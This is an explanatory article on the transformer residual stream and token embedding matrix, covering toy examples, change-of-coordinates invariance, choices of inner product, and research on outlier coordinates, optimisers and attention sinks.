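# The residual stream in transformers and the token embedding matrix that starts it

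## What the embedding matrix and the residual stream are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text, or token, that could come next. For each position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it. The list's starting values come from the token embedding matrix, a lookup table that holds one list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary.

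Researchers who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs spend much of their time on the embedding matrix and the residual stream. Most of the vocabulary they use comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the AI company Anthropic's study of very small transformers. The idea of the residual stream is slightly older. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

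### Tokens and the lookup

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The number of different tokens is V. For GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, V is 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues built that vocabulary by starting with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merging sequences that occur often, so the tokens can represent any string (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They blocked most merges between letters and punctuation because the vocabulary would otherwise fill up with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They allowed merges with spaces, so a word with a space before it can be a different token from the same word without one.

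Vocabulary size varies widely between model families but hardly at all within them. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 and 201,088 for gpt-oss.

Number the tokens from 1 to V. A one-hot vector x is a column of V zeros with a single 1 in the place of the current token. The embedding matrix W_E has d rows and V columns, where d is the width of the model, and the stream starts at

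h_0 = W_E x

Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the embedding step is a table lookup. Some papers store tokens as rows and reverse the order of the product, which is equivalent. A token's number has no meaning. All the model's initial information about a token is in its column, which training sets along with the other weights.

The embedding matrix is always much wider than it is tall. The GPT-2 figures below come from Radford and colleagues, and the others come from *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians.

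| Model | Vocabulary V | Width d | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| GPT-2, largest | 50,257 | 1,600 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 128,000 | 8,192 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 262,000 | 5,376 | 49 |

In the smallest GPT-2, the embedding matrix has 38.6 million entries, roughly a third of the model's parameters. The share is far smaller in large models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.41 billion embedding parameters for its 31B model, under 5 percent of the total.

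### What a layer reads and what it adds

Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention carries information between positions through several heads that run in parallel, each with its own four matrices. At a given position, a head multiplies the current vector by W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by W_K to get keys, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each position's vector by W_V to get a value, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' averaged values and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues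 show that this is equivalent to each head adding its output separately, so researchers can study heads one at a time.

The MLP processes each position separately. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes it as a collection of independent units, 3,072 per layer in a model with the same shape as the smallest GPT-2. Each unit has a read vector w and a write vector c. It takes the dot product of w with its input z, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the result, and adds φ(w·z) c to the stream. Since c is fixed, the input determines only the size and sign of the multiple of c that the unit adds.

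Neither block reads h itself. Both read a normalised copy. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, the more common choice today, leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square. With N for the normalisation, one layer performs two updates:

h ← h + Attn(N(h))

h ← h + MLP(N(h))

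The stream itself stays unnormalised. Most of normalisation does not interfere with linear analysis. As Elhage and colleagues explain, subtracting the mean and applying the gains are fixed linear steps, which an analyst can fold into the weight matrix that follows. The remaining step, division, scales the whole vector by one number. That number changes from token to token and from layer to layer, so the sizes of contributions that pass through different layers are not directly comparable.

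After the last of the L layers, the unembedding matrix W_U, with V rows and d columns, converts the final state into one score per token, the logit:

logits = W_U N(h_L)

A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. (Applying the same readout to an earlier state is the technique known as the logit lens.)

Because every layer only adds, the final state is a plain sum. Write a_l and m_l for what the attention and the MLP of layer l added:

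h_L = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

This identity holds for every input, but its terms are not independent. m_1 depends on a_1, and a_2 depends on everything before it. Removing one term from the sum is therefore different from removing the part of the model that produced it and running the model again. The term h_0 is the embedding of only the token at this position. Embeddings of earlier tokens enter through the attention terms, after a head has multiplied them by W_V and W_O.

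### Models that depart from the formula

In some variants, the residual stream is still a plain sum. Attention and MLP read the same state in parallel in Pythia, a family of open research models, and both outputs are still added to the stream. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) points out that OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalise each block's output, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia normalise its input. Gemma 4 normalises both the input and the output. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition, so its stream is not a plain sum.

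Two recent designs change more. The small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, have additional per-layer embeddings, so token identity enters again further up and h_0 is no longer its only point of entry. In E2B these extra tables hold 2.34 billion parameters against 400 million for the ordinary one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single vector by several parallel ones, a stack X with n rows of width d, and updates it as

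X ← B X + C F(A X)

where F is an attention or MLP block, A mixes the n rows into one input, C distributes the output over the rows, and B mixes the rows among themselves. All three depend partly on the current input. Follow the formula through several layers and the embedding reaches the end multiplied by a product of B matrices, so the expansion needs those factors in front of every term. The DeepSeek team constrains B to have non-negative entries with rows and columns summing to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying anything. In a trained model with four such rows, *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that reading and writing at a given layer typically span only about two of them. Results from ordinary transformers may well carry over, but one has to check this for each measurement.

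### Where position enters

h_0 = W_E x does not depend on the token's position. GPT-2 and its predecessor add position information at the start, using a second learned table W_P that has one column per position. The first GPT, described by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, adds the position vector to the token's embedding, and GPT-2 does the same. Each GPT-2 token therefore has 1,024 possible starting vectors, one for each position in the context window.

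Most current models use rotary encodings instead. Inside each attention head, the model rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, and the dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between them. As *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes, such encodings never enter the stream. In a plain rotary model h_0 is exactly a column of W_E, which makes these models cleaner objects for studying the embedding matrix. (Some models, ModernBERT among them, also normalise the embedding before the first layer.)

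The stream of a rotary model may still carry information about absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that attention in such models still distinguishes absolute positions. One cause is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the softmax has more terms at later positions. Another is that the first token can attend only to itself, so its stream follows a fixed course from its embedding upward, and later heads read from it. Replacing the embedding of the marker that opens the text removed 40 percent of this second effect at early positions.

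### Why "input basis" is a loose phrase

People sometimes call the token embeddings the model's input basis. The phrase is handy but wrong in a way that has consequences, and a small case with d = 2 and V = 3 is enough to show why. Let the tokens be A, B and C, with embeddings

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1)

A vector is a list of d numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. Its direction is where the arrow points, regardless of its length. The dot product of a vector h with a vector u of length one gives the amount of h that lies along u. A subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, that contains all sums and multiples of its vectors. The span of some vectors is the smallest subspace that contains them, and it consists of everything one can reach by scaling and adding them. A basis of the full d-dimensional space is a set of vectors that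 spans it, with none of them redundant. A basis always has exactly d members, and every vector in the space can be written as a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way.

A and B form a basis of the plane. A, B and C together also span the plane, but they are not a basis because A + B + C = 0, so adding this sum to any linear combination of them leaves the result unchanged. For example, the vector (2, 1) equals 2A + B, A − C and 3A + 2B + C.

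Real models are in the same situation on a larger scale. Dar and colleagues note that W_E has a right-inverse when d is at most V and the matrix has full rank. The embeddings then span the whole space, so every residual vector is some combination of them. But in the smallest GPT-2, the combinations that produce a given vector form a family with 50,257 − 768 = 49,489 free parameters. "This state is two parts A and one part B" therefore describes the state only given a rule for choosing among the combinations, and different rules give different answers.

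The rows of the embedding matrix are an overcomplete set of labelled starting points for the residual stream, meaning that they span the space and there are more of them than it needs. In a rotary model, the stream at each position starts at one of only V values, where V is the vocabulary size, so its starting value identifies the token. After the first layer adds its output, the state may lie anywhere in the space, and the token with the nearest embedding doesn't necessarily describe what the state represents.

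### A model with no layers

Elhage and colleagues begin with the smallest possible transformer, one that looks up an embedding and immediately applies the unembedding. Leave out normalisation and its logits are W_U W_E x. Give the three-token model these unembedding rows:

A = (−1, −1), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1)

Each logit is the dot product of the current token's embedding with one of these rows. When the current token is C, the logit of A is (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 2.

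| Current token | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| B (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C (−1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | A |

The model cycles from A to B to C and back to A. The softmax gives the predicted token a probability of 67 percent after A or B and 91 percent after C. The unembedding rows are the same three vectors as the embeddings, but assigned to different tokens. For example, the row for B equals the embedding of A. W_U therefore does not undo W_E. If it did, the model would repeat its input.

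This model predicts the next token using only the nine numbers in the table, so its output after A is the same whether the text so far was "C A" or "B B A". Suppose A appears a thousand times in the training text, followed by B 700 times and by C 300 times, and an earlier token always determines which one follows. The model must still make the same prediction in all thousand cases. Its average loss is lowest when it gives B a probability of 70 percent and C 30 percent, matching the observed frequencies. For any tokens a and b, the best logit for b after a is the logarithm of how often b follows a, plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The frequencies of adjacent token pairs are called bigram statistics.

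A real model can only approximate them. A full table of token pairs for GPT-2 would have 50,257 squared, or about 2.5 billion, entries, and a product of matrices that passes through 768 dimensions has far fewer free parameters.

The same product appears in every larger transformer. If the final normalisation is held at a fixed scale, multiplying the sum for h_L by W_U splits the logits into one part per term. The part from h_0 is W_U W_E x, the direct path, which still contains no information about any other token. Other parts of the model also capture some of the pair statistics, so the direct path no longer has to match them alone. Elhage and colleagues find that it tends to represent pairs that broader grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

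Suppose the toy model also has one attention head, which writes (−1, 1) at a token A whenever the previous token was also A. The direct path still contributes (−1, 1, 0) to the logits of A, B and C, and the head contributes (0, −1, 1). Their sum is (−1, 0, 1), so the head changes the model's prediction after "A A" from B to C.

### A channel with limited room

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. A head in layer 2 can influence a unit in layer 9 by adding a vector to the stream that has a component along the unit's read vector. No coordinate is special by design, since rotating all the axes together with the matrices that use them would leave the outputs unchanged. One part can directly affect a later part only if the subspace it writes to overlaps with the subspace the later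 part reads from.

The residual stream has limited room for what the layers write to it. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP units, or 48 units for each of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the attention heads share the same space. Elhage and colleagues call the stream's capacity its bandwidth. They also report that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space to the layers.

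They suggest that models use superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions along directions that are not orthogonal. The toy embeddings do this with three tokens in two dimensions. The result is interference. A unit that detects A by taking the dot product with (1, 0) gets 1 for A and 0 for B, but −1 for C. Interference can be much smaller in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096, so a model can use a great many directions with only slight interference between any two.

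Of the claims in Elhage and colleagues' account, the one about memory has held up least well since. They say that information a layer has added persists in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it by adding its negative. A unit whose write vector points opposite to its read vector does this, and they saw some units of this kind, as well as heads that seemed to do something similar. The claim is correct as algebra, because no term ever drops out of the sum. But later layers receive only the total. In the toy model, the head turned A's (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is the embedding of B, so any later layer that reads only this position gets the same input as if the token had been B. Whether information persists in a useful sense depends on how often layers write over each other, which has to be measured.

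Layers often partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the vector each layer adds and the vector the next layer adds, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was around −0.2, and for some pairs of layers it reached −0.4. For two writes of equal length, −0.2 means that the next layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one wrote. Independent random vectors of the same dimension would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern is absent early in training and grows as training continues. Changing the strength of one layer's write also changed the next layer's correction.

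GPT-2, the model people study most, does not show this pattern, but that isn't enough to conclude that the 2021 picture fits it, because reversal by the very next layer is only one way to lose information. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and found that a write made before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the readout, while one made in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths.

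Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the directions each part of GPT-2 writes to with the directions every later part reads from. Heads and MLP units in every layer align with the embedding matrix more than chance would produce, and among MLP units the alignment grows with depth. This doesn't establish that late layers still read the input token's embedding, because the weights show which channels are possible, not what passes through them. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for input and output, so a late unit that aligns with a token's embedding may be responding to a prediction that is forming rather than to information left over from the input.

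## Decide which measurements depend on the choice of axes

Most measurements of the residual stream are cosines, lengths or the values of single coordinates. Some of these describe what the model computes, but others would differ in a second model that has different weights and returns the same output for every input. We can tell them apart by changing the stream's coordinates, adjusting the weights to compensate, and checking which measurements change.

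### The same model in other coordinates

Leaving out normalisation for now, we can multiply everything that writes to the stream on the left by any invertible d-by-d matrix M. W_E becomes M W_E, each head's W_O becomes M W_O, and each MLP unit's write vector c becomes M c. We then multiply everything that reads from the stream on the right by M⁻¹. W_Q becomes W_Q M⁻¹, and W_K, W_V, W_U and the MLP read vectors, written as rows, change in the same way.

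In the altered model, a token's stream starts at M W_E x = M h_0. The first head's query is W_Q M⁻¹ M h_0 = W_Q h_0, the same as before. Its keys and values are unchanged for the same reason, and so are its attention weights. The head therefore writes M times its old output, and the stream becomes M(h_0 + a_1). At the MLP, M⁻¹ cancels M before the nonlinearity φ acts, so each unit has its old activation and writes M times its old vector. The same cancellation happens in every layer, so the final stream is M h_L. The unembedding then computes W_U M⁻¹ M h_L = W_U h_L, the old logits.

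*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the argument works because M never has to pass through φ. The argument therefore does not apply to the units inside an MLP, where φ acts on each unit separately and mixing the units would change the result.

The same M has to be used at every layer, because the residual connection copies h from each layer to the next. In an ordinary model, coordinate 10 after layer 3 is therefore the same axis as coordinate 10 after layer 9. The compression method *SliceGPT* (2024) uses a different rotation at each block, so it has to insert an extra matrix into the residual connection.

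The three-token model from the previous section shows what can move. Let M stretch the first axis by 2.

| Token | Embedding | After stretching | Unembedding row | Adjusted row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−½, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, 0) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

When the current token is C, the logit of A is (−½)(−2) + (−1)(−1) = 2, as before, and the other eight logits are also unchanged. But the cosine of A and C moves from −0.71 to −0.89, and that of B and C from −0.71 to −0.45. C is at the same angle to A and B in the original model, but at a much larger angle to A than to B in the stretched model. Since the two models compute the same function, that function doesn't determine how the angle between A and C compares with the angle between B and C.

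### What normalisation rules out

Normalisation restricts the choice of M. RMSNorm without its gain is N(h) = h / rms(h), where rms(h) is the length of h divided by √d. After M⁻¹ cancels M, a reader in the altered model receives h / rms(Mh) instead of h / rms(h). The outputs stay the same only if M preserves the length of every vector or multiplies all lengths by one common factor. The division removes a common factor, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves.

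The matrices that preserve length are the orthogonal ones, which satisfy QᵀQ = I. They are rotations and reflections, both called "rotations" below. For these matrices, N(Qh) = Q N(h), so the cancellation works again. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves, operation by operation, that rotating the input to a transformer block rotates its output.

With RMSNorm added before its unembedding, the toy model shows why a stretch fails. The original model gives B a probability of 77 percent after A, but the stretched model gives it 58 percent, because the embedding of A is now twice as long and the division halves its effect. After B, whose embedding did not change, C keeps its 77 percent. No single W_U restores the original predictions after all three tokens. The original W_U would restore the 77 percent after A, because normalisation turns (2, 0) and (1, 0) into the same vector. It would not restore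 the predictions after C, because the normalised (−2, −1) still points in a different direction from (−1, −1), so B and C no longer get equal logits there.

The learned gains g break this symmetry, because scaling each coordinate by its own number and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Folding the gains into the reading matrices, by replacing each W with W diag(g), allows every rotation again. In a model with tied embeddings, folding the final gain into W_U means that W_U is no longer the transpose of W_E. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) derives the same hierarchy in its analysis of which weights an outsider could recover from a model's outputs. The allowed maps are any invertible map without normalisation, orthogonal maps with RMSNorm, and a narrower set with LayerNorm.

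LayerNorm is stricter because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the component of h along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with this step only if it takes the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. For d = 768, this condition reduces the number of free parameters in a rotation only slightly, from 294,528 to 293,761.

*SliceGPT* removes even this restriction. LayerNorm removes the component along the all-ones vector before any layer reads the stream, so one can delete that component from everything that writes to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, so subtracting the mean does nothing and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a formula for this conversion, in which the matrix I − 11ᵀ/d subtracts the mean and 1 is the all-ones vector.

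A direction that the model doesn't read can still distort measurements. For example, the states (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 5 to every coordinate gives (6, 5, 4) and (6, 3, 6), which have a cosine of 0.95. A LayerNorm model treats both pairs identically because LayerNorm subtracts each state's mean. In GPT-2 or Pythia, which use LayerNorm, one should therefore subtract the mean before computing any cosine.

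### Which measurements survive

The table sorts common measurements by what leaves them unchanged. The middle column assumes that each normalisation factor is frozen at its original value, as in most linear analyses.

| Measurement | Any invertible map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, attention weights, activations of MLP units | same | same |
| Reader-writer products such as W_U W_E | same | same |
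| Rank, linear dependence, whether two subspaces intersect | same | same |
| Lengths, distances and cosines | changes | same |
| Variances along principal axes, participation ratio | changes | same |
| Single coordinates, the largest coordinate, sparsity | changes | changes |

Changing the axes leaves reader-writer products the same because M⁻¹ and M cancel. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) calls these products virtual weights, since the product of a later layer's reading matrix and an earlier layer's writing matrix acts like a direct connection between the two layers. The dot product of an MLP unit's read and write vectors also stays the same, so if it is negative in one model, it is negative in all equivalent models, and the unit counteracts part of what it reads. The cosine of these two vectors stays the same only under rotations, because stretching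 changes their lengths.

The cosines of about −0.2 that Patrawala and colleagues found between successive layers' writes belong to the fourth row. They have a definite value in a given model, because normalisation rules out every change of axes except rotations and a common scale, but that doesn't make them meaningful. A transformer uses the length of a state only to compute one divisor per token at each normalisation, and it never compares two states by their cosine. If that divisor is held fixed, stretching the axes again changes the cosines without changing what the model computes.

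*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) transformed the representations in image classification networks and compensated in the next layer, which left each network's function unchanged. The more unevenly the transformation stretched the space, the more the cosines shifted and the more images had different nearest neighbours. Lists of "nearest tokens" in a language model can depend on the choice of axes in the same way.

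### What the embedding matrix fixes

A downloaded model is one member of this family of equivalent models, and its embedding matrix alone determines its coordinates if W_E has rank d. Suppose M leaves every token vector unchanged, so that M W_E = W_E. Since W_E has rank d, d of its columns form a basis. A linear map that leaves a basis unchanged leaves every vector unchanged, so M must be the identity. In the toy model, M A = A means that the first column of M is (1, 0), and M B = B means that the second is (0, 1).

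Swapping the two axes exchanges A and B and leaves C where it is. The set of three vectors stays the same, so the swap is detectable only from their labels.

If two copies of a model differ by an unknown change of coordinates M, multiplying the second copy's embedding matrix by a right-inverse of the first copy's gives the M that lines them up. If the resulting matrix doesn't map each token's embedding in the first copy to that token's embedding in the second, no change of coordinates relates the two models.

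W_E does not determine which angles to trust, because each token also has one definite vector in the stretched toy model, but the cosines there are different.

### Which inner product to use

A cosine requires an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The general form is uᵀGv, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product uses G = I. When a change of axes turns every vector h into Mh, uᵀGv keeps its value if G becomes M⁻ᵀGM⁻¹. The dot product keeps G = I, so its values are preserved only under rotations, but a G computed from the model's own vectors or weights can change as required.

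Whitening, the best-known example, sets G = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of a set of states. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean, rescaling the space so that the states have the same variance in every direction, and taking ordinary dot products. Whitened cosines don't change under any invertible M.

One reason to whiten is that a few directions with very large variance can dominate a measurement. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which a score for linear structure is high only because of one dominant direction. Whitening lowers the score to 0.509.

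Whitening can also erase the original angles between embeddings. It gives every pair of the three toy embeddings a cosine of −0.5, with or without the stretch. Any d + 1 tokens that span d dimensions after centring likewise end up equally far apart. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so some information remains, but whitening still amplifies the directions in which the states hardly vary. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* reports variances from 0.015 to 36.6 along the principal axes in a small experiment on handwritten digits. Whitening therefore enlarges the lowest-variance direction about 49-fold relative to the highest-variance one. If the low-variance directions contain mostly noise, the whitened cosines will mostly reflect that noise.

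Whitening doesn't select axes either. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that whitened embeddings stay whitened under any further rotation, which also preserves all inner products. Any preferred axes would have to show up in higher moments, such as those that measure how heavy the tails are.

The causal inner product, which Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the output side. Its aim is that directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, come out orthogonal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states it for model states as G = Cov(γ), where γ is the output vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and uses it alongside the plain dot product. (To compare the output vectors themselves, one uses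 the inverse of that covariance.)

This G measures vectors by their effects on the logits. If the normalisation factor is fixed, adding a vector u to the final state changes each token's logit by γ·u, and uᵀCov(γ)u is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary. The causal cosine of two vectors is therefore the correlation between their effects on the logits. In the toy model, A produces the logits (−1, 1, 0) and B produces (−1, 0, 1). Their correlation is 0.5, although their plain cosine is 0. For A and C, the correlation is −0.87. The stretch changes neither correlation because it leaves the logits unchanged.

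The causal inner product suits the last layers much better than the middle ones, because it gives almost no length to a vector that W_U ignores, even if later layers depend on that vector. It also weights all tokens in the vocabulary equally, so a fragment that hardly ever occurs counts as much as "the". Its derivation assumes that concepts that can vary independently are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, which may not hold for real vocabularies. Orthogonality between two concept directions is weak evidence in any case, because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. A claim based on orthogonality therefore needs a comparison with shuffled concept labels.

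The interpretation as a correlation suggests choosing G to fit the question. For example, to test whether two vectors affect a particular layer similarly, one can stack that layer's reading matrices into R and use G = RᵀR. Any directions that R ignores get length zero, which is appropriate for this question. The plain dot product is a reasonable default for describing a model's embeddings, provided the conclusion also holds under at least one of the alternatives.

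### Outlier coordinates in trained models

Tim Dettmers observed that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected if no axis is special by design, because a large feature should then spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why such outliers line up with the coordinate axes.

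They trained a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1280, and counted a value as an outlier if its size exceeded 6. Over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates, and later layers had more such coordinates.

To avoid depending on a threshold, they also used kurtosis. Treat the d coordinates of one state as d samples, and divide the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean by the square of their variance. A random direction in a high-dimensional space looks like a list of independent Gaussian samples, and so does a sum of many random directions. Gaussian samples have a kurtosis of 3. A higher average over many tokens means that some axes are special. (The converse fails, since features whose own values are Gaussian would also give 3.)

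For example, a state with 767 Gaussian coordinates of typical size 1 and one coordinate of 30 has a kurtosis of about 225. The large coordinate also accounts for 54 percent of the squared length, so two otherwise unrelated states that share it have a cosine of about 0.54. A rotation brings the kurtosis down to about 3 but leaves the cosine at 0.54, because it removes the axis-aligned outlier but not the dominant direction.

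In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3 throughout, and randomly rotating the same states brought it to almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes one by one.

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the heavy tails, because its mean and its gains depend on the axes. But after it was replaced with an RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for all coordinates, the model performed as well as before and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

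Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The test was to rotate all the trained weights of the RMSNorm model, which should be fully rotation-invariant, and measure the loss. The loss changed by a tiny amount relative to the baseline of 3.02 nats, and by less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

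The most informative runs used rotations during training. In the shared-rotation model, one fixed random rotation sat between the stream and every layer, so the layers used one set of axes and the stream used another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own random rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues measured the shared-rotation model's stream in the layers' axes, they found heavy tails about as strong as in the baseline. The independent-rotations model had only slight tails in the layers' axes, mainly early on. The outliers thus align with the axes of the stored weights and grow large only when all layers share those axes.

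That left the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.01), plain gradient descent moves along that direction (ignoring the minus sign) whichever axes are used. Adam's first step is the same size in both coordinates, so it moves along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (0.70, 0.71). Adam again takes equal steps in both, but in the original axes this step is along (1, 0).

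Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had excluded the other candidates without training a model with a different optimiser.

### Tests with other optimisers

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters using other optimisers. One of them, OrthoAdam, rotates each parameter's gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. All the runs below use an RMSNorm with a single scale and a modified softmax that allows a head's attention weights to sum to less than one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

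| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each weight separately | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times longer training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times longer training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The cleanest comparison is between OrthoAdam and Adam, because they differ only in their axes and reach nearly the same perplexity in the same number of steps. This strongly supports the 2023 suspicion, though it isn't the whole explanation. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own gain, the kurtosis rose to 381, and with the ordinary softmax it rose to 323. Each gain applies to a single axis, which may be why the gains can bring the outliers back.

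He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, approached the question with optimisers that choose their rotation during training. SOAP runs Adam in axes that it derives from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model, the average kurtosis was 61.4 with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP, and SOAP also had the lower perplexity. Smaller learning rates helped too, as did a larger ε, the constant in Adam's denominator that limits how strongly it rescales small gradients. (Their kurtosis starts from each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs and ranges from 1 to d, so one cannot compare it with the figures above.)

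He and colleagues found outliers under every type of normalisation they tried, even one without learned parameters, which agrees with the 2023 result. But when they removed the normalisation layers and stabilised training by other means, the outliers mostly went away, even with Adam. At 7 billion parameters, the peak kurtosis stayed under 10, compared with more than 600 with normalisation. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation before each block and an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately.

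Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, an optimiser that treats each gradient as a whole matrix and makes its singular values equal. They report excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3).

| Training, 100 billion tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
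| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embedding layers | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embedding layers, single-scale RMSNorm and a learned projection next to the embeddings | 0.04 |

The second row matters most for the embedding matrix. Using Adam only for the embedding layers kept most of the effect, even though every other matrix had a different optimiser. Adding just one of the two architectural changes to that setup left an excess kurtosis of 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change. With both changes, the stream stayed free of outliers throughout a trillion tokens of training.

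Compression results from Park and colleagues show how much a change of axes can matter. Rounding numbers to 4 bits, which acts on each coordinate separately, raised the perplexity of an Adam-trained model to 14,476, and a standard correction method reduced it only to 3,723. With *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates the stream to spread outliers over many coordinates, the perplexity was 16.62.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

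The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, occur mostly at the first token or at a delimiter. They sit in a few fixed coordinates and hardly depend on the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes a common definition, which is a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median size.

The same tokens usually attract a large share of attention, so researchers call them attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The surplus attention tends to go to the first token, the only one every position can attend to.

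Normalisation links massive activations to attention sinks. Suppose a state with d = 4096 has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1. Its root mean square is 15.7, so after RMSNorm the large coordinate is 64 and the others have size 0.06. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the rest of the state contained, and a head can use it to produce a nearly constant key. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this sequence in Llama and Qwen models, from the massive activation to a sparse, near-constant vector to the sink.

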